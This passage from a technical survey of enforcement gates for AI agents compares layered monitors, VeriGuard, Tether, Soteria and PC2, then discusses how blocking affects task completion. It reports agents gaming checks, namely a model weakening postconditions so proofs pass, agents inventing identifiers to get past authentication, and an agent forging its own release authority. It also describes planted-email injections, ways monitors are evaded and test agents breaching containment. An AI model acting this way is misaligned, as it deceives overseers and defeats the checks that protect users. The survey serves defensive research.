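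satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

"Presumably" means the verdict comes from a heuristic, such as a search for suspicious words. The merged verdict is the most severe one. By default, the gate blocks definite violations and refers presumed violations to a person. Under a stricter setting, it blocks both.

Suppose the payment assistant proposes an email to a decorator who is not on the approved list. The user has not revoked access, so the revocation check returns "satisfied". A word filter finds what looks like a diagnosis and returns "presumably violated", and this becomes the merged verdict. By default, the user then decides whether the email goes out.

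Some conditions matter only in combination with others. For example, an agent may email an unapproved recipient if the email contains no personal data. Kekatos and colleagues treat such a condition as a guard, which activates the policy but is not itself a violation. If the guard is false, as it would be if the decorator were on the approved list, the policy returns "satisfied" whatever the filter finds. Adding a guard can therefore remove refusals but cannot create new ones.

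Kekatos and colleagues treat any test on a missing fact as false, which can disable a guard, so that the policy switches off and lets the action through. None of the four verdicts means "unknown", because "presumably" describes how the judgement is made, not a lack of data. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software gives actions a separate "unevaluated" state when no check reaches a verdict, and excludes them from its compliance figures.

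Kekatos and colleagues tested every combination of monitors on nine attacks in the evacuation scenario.

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one | 7 |
| Any two | 3 to 5 |
| All three, presumed violations referred to a person | 1 |
| All three, presumed violations blocked | 0 |

The monitors did not refuse any of the nine legitimate runs. The one attack that succeeded under the default setting was referred to a person, which counted as a success for the attacker in the test.

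The text monitor labels sensitive records for the other two monitors. When Kekatos and colleagues supplied those labels without the text monitor, the other two let through three attacks instead of five. Much of the benefit of combining the monitors therefore comes from one supplying facts the others need.

The researchers designed the attacks against their own policies, and with only nine attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 30%. No attack got through in 400 generated scenarios either, but these were variations on the same types of attack. The text monitor is a fixed list of words, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing defeats it. Personal data reworded to pass a filter would therefore get past this combination too, unless another monitor flagged it.

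AgentBound, a framework from June 2026, merges verdicts from different authorities instead of different kinds of check. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give each authority three possible verdicts: permit, review and deny. The most restrictive verdict wins, all limits apply together, and all obligations add up. A transfer of 240 pounds to a new payee might produce these verdicts:

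| Authority | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The access the user granted | Permit | At most 500 pounds |
| The user's rules of conduct | Review | The user approves new payees |
| The bank's terms for this action | Permit | At most 300 pounds |
| Merged | Review | At most 300 pounds, with the user's approval |

If the granted access did not cover transfers, the user would have to extend it before her approval at the review stage could allow this one. In AgentBound, an action runs only if the merged verdict is "permit" and every obligation is met, but the paper does not explain how "review" becomes "permit" after approval. Presumably the gate evaluates the action again. AgentBound also produces a signed receipt recording which version of each policy applied, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

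Both systems apply the most severe verdict, so their misses and false blocks combine as they would in a gate that blocks an action when either filter flags it.

### Assumptions that every layer shares

Layers that make different mistakes can still fail together if they rely on the same assumption. Suppose three independent checks miss 10%, 20% and 10% of violations, so 0.2% get past all three. If 0.5% of violations take a route that none of the checks covers, about 0.7% get through. More checks on the covered routes cannot bring the total below 0.5%.

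**Every action passes the gate.** Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could put a record in a forbidden location without triggering the location check. They found these gaps by accident, through an audit, a test that reordered steps and a live run. They then wrote a test that tries every tool that can place a record and checks that each attempt is refused.

AI developers had more serious failures of containment in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. In another test that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about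 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Rules for a test cannot contain an agent that has a way out of the test environment, and monitoring each agent separately can miss coordination between them. A correctly configured sandbox makes it safer to assume that every action passes through the gate, because it closes all other routes.

A monitor's guarantee depends on a true record of events. In Kekatos and colleagues' system, an agent could grant itself the authority to release a record, and the monitor for the order of events accepted this authority as genuine. They fixed this by recording who issued each authority and ignoring any that the agent issued itself. Even before the fix, the location monitor blocked the release because it didn't rely on the forged approval. A second layer is most useful when, as here, it relies on different evidence from the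 first.

Accidental errors in the record can be just as damaging. An early version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' software stored the same fact in two formats. The software enforced a rule about personal data correctly, but always evaluated it as false when measuring compliance. The same contract therefore produced two different compliance rates, with no error message.

**The monitor is protected.** This is Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof, and it extends to the data the mechanism reads. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised AgentBound's signing keys, decision engine or policy store. The payment assistant's approved list needs the same protection because all three layers rely on it.

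## Systems that join proofs, rules and monitoring

Four systems from 2025 and 2026 build the proof and the gate together. They differ mainly in the subject of the proof, which can be the policy's code, the policy's effect over a whole run, the agent's plan, or each tool call. That choice determines which mistakes the proof can catch and what the operator must still assume without proof.

### Proving the policy code: VeriGuard

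Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function. The operator supplies a request in plain language and a description of the agent's task, data and surroundings. From these, the model writes the function and lists the arguments it needs. It also writes preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. For P2, the cap of 1,000 pounds per payee per day, the function might be

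```
def allow_transfer(total: int, amount: int) -> bool:
    return total + amount <= 1000
```

The precondition would be that the total is not negative and the amount is positive. The postcondition would be that if the function returns True, the total plus the amount is at most 1,000.

The draft then goes through three stages:

1. **Validation.** A model looks for ambiguities and turns them into questions for the user, such as whether a refund restores part of the allowance. If nobody is available to answer, another component picks the most plausible reading and records it as an assumption.
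2. **Testing.** A model writes test cases, and ordinary software runs them. Failures go back to the generator, up to a set number of attempts.
3. **Verification.** Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold, the function finishes and the postconditions hold. A failed proof produces an error or a counterexample, which also goes back to the generator.

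After a failed proof, the model may revise either the function or the conditions. If the first draft doesn't add the proposed amount to the total, the model could fix the function or weaken the postcondition to match it, and the proof would succeed either way. The tests might expose the weakened postcondition, but a model writes those too. The loop ends after a maximum number of attempts, so an operator should check that the last one passed.

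Once deployed, VeriGuard runs the function before each action. An agent's data is often unstructured, so in the experiments a language model reads it and fills in the function's arguments. This is the weakest point in the design. If the day's total is 750 pounds and the model fills in 75, the function allows another 300, even though the proof about the function is still correct. A planted email that states a false total might cause that error. The developer can avoid it for P2 by taking the total from a counter in the harness. For P1, however, the only difficult decision is whether the data contains personal data, and the language model makes that decision when it fills in the argument.

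Miculicich and colleagues say they aim to prove an agent's actions correct before the agent takes them. The verifier Nagini proves only that the function that checks the actions meets its stated conditions. The operator must also trust Nagini, the model that extracts the arguments and the software that intercepts the actions.

When the function finds a violation, VeriGuard can end the whole task, block the one action, withhold the tool's result so that the agent has to think again, or tell the agent which policy it broke and ask for a new plan. Miculicich and colleagues experimented with all four responses. Their tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, on three benchmarks:

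- Agent Security Bench has ten agents in settings such as finance and commerce, and 400 attack tools. It measures both how many attacks succeed and how many of the original tasks the agent still completes.
- EICU-AC has an agent answer questions about intensive-care patients. The agent must refuse if the answer needs data that the user's role does not cover.
- Mind2Web-SC adds rules that bar certain users from certain activities on the web.

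One baseline on Agent Security Bench uses a model to judge directly whether the action complies, given the same information as VeriGuard. This comparison is fair because any advantage VeriGuard has over this baseline must come from using a verified function, not from having more information. The tests cover the whole pipeline, so errors in extracting the arguments rightly count against VeriGuard.

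### Inferring what a command does: Tether

Filling in arguments is harder still when the agent can use a command line, because a short command can start a program that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the command somewhere harmless and observing its effects.

Suppose the payment assistant proposes

```
python3 tidy_invoices.py
```

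The script sorts invoices into folders, but one of its lines also sends a medical letter to an outside website. A rule that searches the command for a web address or the name of an upload program finds neither. Tether handles the command as follows:

1. It runs the script in a temporary sandbox. The script can read the real files, but any changes go into a scratch area.
2. It records the script's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read it or contact another computer.
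3. The script reads the letter and tries to contact the website. A local proxy holds the outgoing request.
4. A component called Isolate translates the recorded calls into an abstract action, uploadNet(letter, website).
5. The monitor looks up the letter's label, which is Sensitive. The policy forbids sending sensitive files to that website, so the monitor denies the action.
6. Tether drops the request and discards the script's changes to files.

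The monitor keeps labels from one command to the next. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may upload a harmless status report to GitHub but must not upload the company's inventory.

| Command | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | deny |

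The first and last commands are identical, so a rule based only on the proposed command cannot allow one and deny the other. If the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, each copy keeps the label, and the same upload rule still applies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon system that adds temporal logic to Cedar. A precise Dogwood rule must list every chain of copies. With three ways to copy a file and chains of up to four copies, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. FORGE's recursive rules avoid this problem, but they follow tool calls, so they don't track the individual copies when a single call runs a script that makes four.

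Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, the text the model has received. Copying a file does not change that label, but displaying the file's contents does. The assistant can therefore back up the medical letter and still send public files to outsiders, but if it reads the letter, the policy blocks later network messages to outside hosts.

#### What Tether proves

Tether's policies and monitor are written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so nobody has to translate between them. Sistla and colleagues prove some facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing denial and that a denied action leaves every label unchanged.

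They also prove seven invariants of the 24-rule policy in their experiments. These hold for runs of any length, under the rules for how labels spread. Three of them are:

- If the agent starts without secret data, nothing labelled Secret ever enters its context.
- Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only the local network and the application's own services.
- Once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator privileges.

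A language model searches for each proof, or for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant. Lean checks whatever the model finds and rejects mistaken proofs. The model may find neither a proof nor such a sequence, in which case it remains unknown whether the invariant holds.

#### What the inference step may get wrong

All these proofs concern abstract actions. No proof shows that Isolate derives the right actions from the system calls, and it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

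Isolate cannot track how data moves inside a program, so if a process reads file A and later writes file B, Isolate treats B as containing data from A. This causes false blocks. For example, a recursive text search opens every file in a folder, so an agent that searches for the word "plumber" counts as having read any secret file there, even if the search prints nothing from it.

The opposite error, a label that stays too low, is more dangerous because the monitor then allows an upload it should deny. This happens when Isolate misses one way of moving data. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps with two kinds of test. In the first, a program generated chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the resulting labels and verdict with the correct ones. In the second, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to steal files or alter protected ones in ten tasks.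 An early version of Isolate missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. Gemini also screened out any action beyond Tether's scope, so the zero rate applies only to the channels Tether traces.

Tether doesn't trace a process that keeps running after its command ends, or data that passes through a database. It decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in its experiments. It blocks some fast methods of moving data, such as shared memory, because it cannot trace them.

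Tether forwards a network request as soon as the policy permits everything the command has done so far. If a later step breaks the policy, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot recall the request. For example, if a script paid the plumber, marked the invoice as paid and then tried to upload the letter, the plumber would be paid but the invoice would still be marked unpaid.

The operator has to trust the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the sandbox, the proxy and Isolate, as well as Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Tether does not yet support counters, so it cannot express P2.

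#### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software work in ten simulated production environments. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, approves or blocks actions.

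| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 344) | Harmless runs flagged (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Neither version of Auto Mode caught attacks hidden inside scripts. On LinuxArena alone, though, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two of 145 attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether flagged 5.0%.

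Tether raised 74 false alarms. Fifty involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven involved undeclared websites. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 denials correct, and an operator might well want to know about them. The other 17 came from searches that opened secret files.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file adds malicious code. Monitors of this kind cannot make that judgement. They could intercept a further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs by banning background processes and database access outright, but these bans would also stop legitimate uses.

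They also developed the policy by running drafts on benchmark traces and revising the rules until harmless runs passed. The results therefore show that one set of rules can fit these tasks, but are weaker evidence about new tasks. Because the runs were recordings, they don't show whether an agent could still finish its task after a denial.

### Verifying a plan and using it for recovery: Soteria

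When Tether denies an action, the agent has to find another way by itself, and it completes fewer tasks as a result. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a verified plan to return to, to try to prevent this.

The preparation happens once for each domain. A language model turns the policy documents and tool definitions into two kinds of formula. A tool contract specifies what a tool requires and returns. A policy specification restricts the order of calls or the source of their data, for instance by requiring a refund to match a reservation the agent has looked up. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add missing ones. In Mondl and colleagues' pipeline, by contrast, only a model judged whether the rules had the right meaning. For Soteria, the whole preparation took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and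 41 formulas.

For each task, a planning model writes a plan as a graph of steps, tool calls and conditions for branching. Before any tool runs, the program verifier Dafny, which relies on an SMT solver, checks that

- every tool call meets the tool's requirements
- the plan never gets stuck and has no impossible branches
- every path through the plan satisfies every policy specification.

In an example from He and colleagues, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not already flown part of it. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. Dafny keeps a separate log of each type of call along every path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log of flight checks is empty, so Dafny rejects the plan and reports the formula that failed. The planner adds the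 check and tries again, with up to eight retries. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent which rules remain unproved.

Planning is easier with sub-plans, which are short verified procedures for common jobs such as a cancellation. With them, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

#### From the plan to the run

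The agent does not have to follow the plan. A component called SpecMonitor adds each proposed call to the record of the run, evaluates the formulas on the extended record and blocks the call if it would break one. If the agent tries to cancel without the flight check, it blocks the cancellation and names the missing step. The agent also has a worklist, a version of the plan that shrinks as results arrive. For example, if a lookup shows that the customer booked 26 hours ago, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. A strict mode limits the agent to the steps the plan allows.

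The proof is about the plan, so it no longer applies once the agent departs from the plan. From then on, SpecMonitor alone keeps the run within the policy, and it cannot prevent every kind of violation. Some formulas depend on a call's result, so SpecMonitor can finish checking them only after the call has run. Others require a later action. For example, one specification requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A verified plan includes this step on every path to completion, but an agent that ignores the plan can write the file and stop. SpecMonitor reports the unmet obligation at the end of the run, which is as much as Ray's theorem allows for P4.

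The operator must trust the formulas, the tool contracts, SpecMonitor, Dafny, and the software that translates plans for Dafny. SpecMonitor does check each result against the tool's contract, and Soteria aborts the run if a result violates the contract.

#### Results on live tasks

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with each of four models. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a language model that judges each call, AgentSpec, and Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a formula, first for the best of these alternatives and then for Soteria.

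| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-Bench, and Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files and documents. Every run with Soteria satisfied all the formulas, compared with 93% of runs with the best alternative.

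Those figures are for a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning retries (at most three). Soteria then averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The ten-point lead in the table may partly be luck, or it may depend on the extra retries.

A test that added the components one at a time, again on the airline tasks, shows where the gains came from.

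| Components | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Verification added | 46% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 38% |
| SpecMonitor added | 60% | 62% |

Verifying the plan had little effect by itself, and the largest rise came with the monitor. The test didn't include a monitor without a plan, so it can't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of the guidance the agent has afterwards.

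The perfect record of compliance is weak evidence that the formulas are right, because He and colleagues measured compliance with the same formulas that SpecMonitor enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. One of their examples suggests that a gap remains. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround that they say the policy does not permit. The printed formula for cancellations accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, so it would allow the workaround if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and also made the flight check.

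Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan for each user message. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, compared with 3.1 cents without a guardrail. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 to 43 cents.

### A proof for every call: proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents PC2, a framework that requires the agent itself to justify each action by submitting a proof with every tool call. PC2 builds on proof-carrying code, a 1997 idea in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

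The process starts with a formal contract. A user may bind her own assistant with one, or a client may sign one with a company whose agent she hires. The contract states conditions that must hold at all times and lists the tools the agent may use. For each tool it includes a model, a description of every state that a call could lead to. A gate called the Airlock then handles each call in this order:

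1. It gives the agent the part of the current state that the contract lets the agent see.
2. The agent proposes a call with a proof written in Lean.
3. The Airlock derives the statement that needs proving, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.
4. A small program checks the proof.
5. If the proof is correct, the call runs. If not, nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

The agent cannot see the full state, so the statement in step 3 has to cover every state that fits what the agent sees and satisfies the contract. For each of these states, the proof must show that the tool's model permits the call and that every state the call could lead to also satisfies the contract.

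For P2, suppose the plumber has already received 750 pounds today and the assistant proposes another 250. If a transfer in the model adds at most its own amount, simple arithmetic proves that the total stays within 1,000. If the model also includes a fee of up to 2 pounds that counts towards the cap, the total could reach 1,002, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. The assistant would have to lower the payment to 248 pounds.

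Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the framework with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. During the session, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and it tries to do so. The Airlock rejects the call because no proof can show that the address is the consulate's. It does this without recognising the email as an attack.

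The hotel ratings come from an "expert", which here is a language model with a prompt that both sides fixed in advance. The contract treats the expert's verdicts as true. P1 would need such an expert to recognise personal data, so it would still depend on a judge that can make mistakes. Someone who can influence what the expert reads, such as a hotel that plants flattering reviews, may also influence the verdict.

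#### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem says that if four assumptions hold, then whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, the contract's conditions are true at every instant from the moment the contract starts until it closes. The assumptions are:

- **Sound checking (A1).** If the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true in the chosen logic.
- **Coverage (A2).** For every call that a tool's model permits, the model includes every state the real operation can reach. That covers states in the middle of the call and changes caused from outside.
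- **Initialisation and control (A3).** The Airlock has a control routine of its own, which starts the contract and runs between the agent's calls. It starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the conditions, and afterwards it preserves them.
- **Execution integrity (A4).** The Airlock runs exactly as specified. One operation follows another without a gap, the Airlock reads the current state after each, and no call runs without an accepted proof for that call.

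The argument is by induction over the operations in the run. The contract starts in a state that satisfies its conditions (A2 and A3). Any later operation that begins in such a state is either the control routine or a call from the agent. If it is the control routine, every state in the routine's model satisfies the conditions (A3), and the model includes whatever really happens (A2). If it is a call from the agent, the checker has accepted a proof (A4), the proved statement is true (A1), and the statement applies to the call's real effects (A2). Either way, the conditions hold throughout the operation and at its end, where the next one begins.

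The state may change while the agent is working on a proof. The agent therefore specifies a number of control steps, and its proof must cover every state those steps could produce. If the control routine runs more than that many times before the call is ready, the agent has to start again from a newer view of the state.

None of the assumptions is about the agent, so the theorem still applies even if an attacker has taken over the model completely. The most vulnerable assumption is coverage. If the bank charges a currency fee that the transfer tool's model omits, the assistant can exceed the cap even with a valid proof for every payment. The conditions also concern the state as the tools would report it. Ciliberto and colleagues treat the question of when this protects anything in the real world as separate.

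#### How it differs from an ordinary gate

Ray's gate has to decide each call by itself, which limits the policies it can enforce. The Airlock only checks a proof, so a contract can contain conditions that no program could decide. This sacrifices transparency, because a compliant call cannot run if the agent fails to find a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues expect automated tools and AI theorem provers to find most proofs. They list definitions, theorems, reusable modules and an implementation in Lean as contributions, but no benchmark of agents. Such a benchmark would be necessary to estimate how often a capable agent fails to find a proof for a compliant call.

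The Airlock can also act without waiting for a proposal, which helps with deadlines. In the travel contract, the control routine closes the contract and refunds the agency's fee if time is running out. If a version of P4 required a confirmation within ten minutes, the routine could send the confirmation itself. The developer would first have to prove that the confirmation arrives in time, which can't be proved from an accurate model of an email server that sometimes fails. The routine could instead close the contract before the deadline. This would satisfy the formula in the standard template, because the formula's conditions apply only while the contract is open, but the plumber would still have no confirmation.

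### Layers and remaining gaps

All four systems combine some form of proof with a check on each action. None includes a statistical monitor of drift, so a slow rise in permitted but unusual emails would pass unless someone had written a rule to count them.

| System | What the proof covers | Check on each action | Use of the run's history | Statistical drift monitoring | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
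| VeriGuard | The policy function meets its stated conditions | The function runs on arguments that a model fills in | Only what the arguments contain | No | Wrong arguments, or conditions that do not match the request |
| Tether | The policy keeps its invariants over runs of any length | Rules apply to actions inferred from system calls | Labels on files and on the agent's context | No | Wrong inferences, untraced channels and harmful content in permitted files |
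| Soteria | Every path through a fully verified plan satisfies the formulas | SpecMonitor evaluates the formulas | The record of all tool calls | No | Wrong or missing formulas, and obligations the agent leaves unmet |
| PC2 | Each call keeps the contract, according to the tool's model | The Airlock checks the agent's proof | Whatever the contract's state records | No | Effects missing from a tool's model, and compliant calls for which the agent finds no proof |

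## What enforcement does to task completion, and how it is measured

A gate keeps the payment assistant within its policies by refusing calls, but a refusal can also leave the user's plumber unpaid. The reduction in completed tasks varies widely. AgentSpec's household rules lowered the robot's completion of safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%, while other gates prevent most tasks from being completed. The measured reduction also depends on how the agent reacts to a refusal and on who scores the result.

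### Four rates and a hundred tasks

Researchers mostly report these four rates:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.
- **Violation rate** is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the policy. Some papers count actions instead of runs.
- **Task success rate** is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly, whether or not it breaks the policy on the way.
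- **Safe success rate** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the policy.

For n tasks, let Sᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it breaks the policy during that task. Then

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

If the policy forbids what the user asks for, a refusal counts as completing the task.

Suppose the assistant receives 100 payment tasks, and its policy requires it to verify a new payee's account before paying. In 80 tasks, it proposes a transfer without verifying the account. In the other 20, it follows the policy but completes only eight of them. Without a gate, all 80 forbidden transfers go through, and 60 of them complete the task.

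A gate blocks 76 of the 80 transfers. After a block, the assistant verifies the account and finishes the task in four cases, and gives up in the other 72. It also finishes the task in all four cases where the gate misses the transfer.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden transfers blocked | 0% | 95% |
| Violation rate | 80% | 4% |
| Task success rate | 68% | 16% |
| Safe success rate | 8% | 12% |

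The gate stops nearly every violation, but the assistant finishes only 12 tasks safely. It finished even fewer safely without the gate, so the gate didn't cause the low number. If planted emails had prompted 20 of the forbidden transfers and the gate missed one of them, the attack success rate would be 5%. A gate that refused every call would reduce the violation rate, the attack success rate and the safe success rate to zero.

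### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured a similar pattern on τ-bench's simulated customer service. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with two small open-weight models. GPT-OSS-20B had up to 15 turns per task, and GLM-4-9B had up to 30. They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling** runs every call that the model proposes.
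- **Triad** has the same model plan a step, propose a call and then check the call for general errors.
- **Triad-Safety** adds the domain's policy rules to the checking prompt.

In both Triad designs, a rejected call goes back to the model with the reason. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call runs anyway. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and treating those runs as failures would hardly change the results.

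A script then checked every run for three kinds of violation: acting before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using a made-up identifier. The table gives task success first and safe success second.

| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
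| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier rejected 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, but safe success never rose above 0.6%. Safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. Planning and checking also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

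#### Why so few tasks ended safely

They attribute the low rates to agents recognising a violation but failing to find a permitted alternative. After a rejection, the agent often repeats itself or stalls. It also invents identifiers to get past authentication. In one retail run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task without verifying the customer. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, 93.7% of runs contained a made-up identifier.

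Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that agents stall after a block because models see few refusals in training. The block would put the model in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to err, and each error would make the situation less familiar. In imitation learning theory, mistakes over T steps can then grow in proportion to T² instead of T. Nobody has tested this on blocked agents.

The data only partly support a recovery gap. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. Runs succeeded 18.7% of the time when the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither happened and 7.7% when both did. These figures include unsafe successes, and harder tasks may lead to more rejections, but they don't suggest that a rejection alone usually prevented success.

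Another explanation is that the verifier's published prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for data, so the "John Doe" lookup would have passed. The audit counted such lookups as violations, but the interception rate presumably excludes them. A verifier that caught 94% of them could hardly have left made-up identifiers in at least 90% of the runs it checked.

Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. This is a provenance rule like those in FORGE. The gate would also have to accept identifiers the customer typed, or it would reject the first lookup.

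Both models are small, and one copy of each had to plan, act and check itself. The turn limit also affected GLM-4-9B, whose airline success under Tool-Calling fell from 28.7% to 17.3% when Sah and colleagues counted only the first 15 turns, while GPT-OSS-20B had stopped improving by then. Larger models can do far better. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 90% of similar tasks safely when Soteria guided it back to a plan after an action was blocked. The 5% figure is therefore not a sound estimate for current agents.

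### When blocking changes the next proposal

In one test, generic policies flagged 29% of benign AgentDojo runs. The test replayed runs recorded without a gate, and such replays can't show how an agent would respond to a block.

Ray proves that ungated recordings and judge scores, however many are collected, cannot in general be used to determine how much permitted work a gate will stop. Suppose two assistants each begin with a transfer that may break the policy. If the gate allows it, both follow it with something harmless, so their ungated recordings look the same. If the gate blocks it, the first assistant turns to a permitted action, while the second may try another forbidden transfer. Suppose also that the judge gives every proposal the same score. To prevent all violations, the gate must block the first transfer from either assistant. It can then let the first assistant continue, but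 it must block the second one again, which sometimes stops a permitted action. The gate therefore stops more permitted work for the second assistant, even though the two have identical ungated recordings and judge scores.

A small model from the same paper puts numbers on the problem. A judge gives the assistant's first proposed transfer a high or a low score:

| Score | How often | Chance of a violation |
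|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 80% |
| Low | 60% | 20% |

If the gate allows the transfer, the run ends. Without a gate, the violation rate is therefore

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

The developer considers blocking anything with a high score. In her recordings, this would leave only the low-scoring violations, so she expects a violation rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

In a live run, however, the assistant tries again after the gate blocks a high-scoring transfer. The gate allows the second proposal because it gets a low score, but 60% of these proposals are violations. This adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percentage points to the violation rate, bringing it to 36%, three times the rate estimated from the recordings.

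The developer can get back to 12% if the gate records that it blocked a high-scoring transfer and also blocks the retry. The average number of permitted transfers blocked per run then rises from 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Ray also ran a small agent live on AgentDojo, with 949 runs per condition. The gates used judges with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
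|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The fall in attacks with the larger judge could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without that judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. For the smaller judge, the numbers were 34 and 5. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what agents do. Some might be random variation, if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Repeating the ungated runs would show how many to expect by chance.

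### What each evaluator misses

A safe success rate also depends on whoever decides that a task succeeded and that the agent kept to the policy. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 runs on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks in several ways. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The evaluators were:

- **Benchmark scoring**, which compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
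- **A model as judge**, which reads the transcript, with or without the policy.
- **A commitment check**, which compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one occurred.

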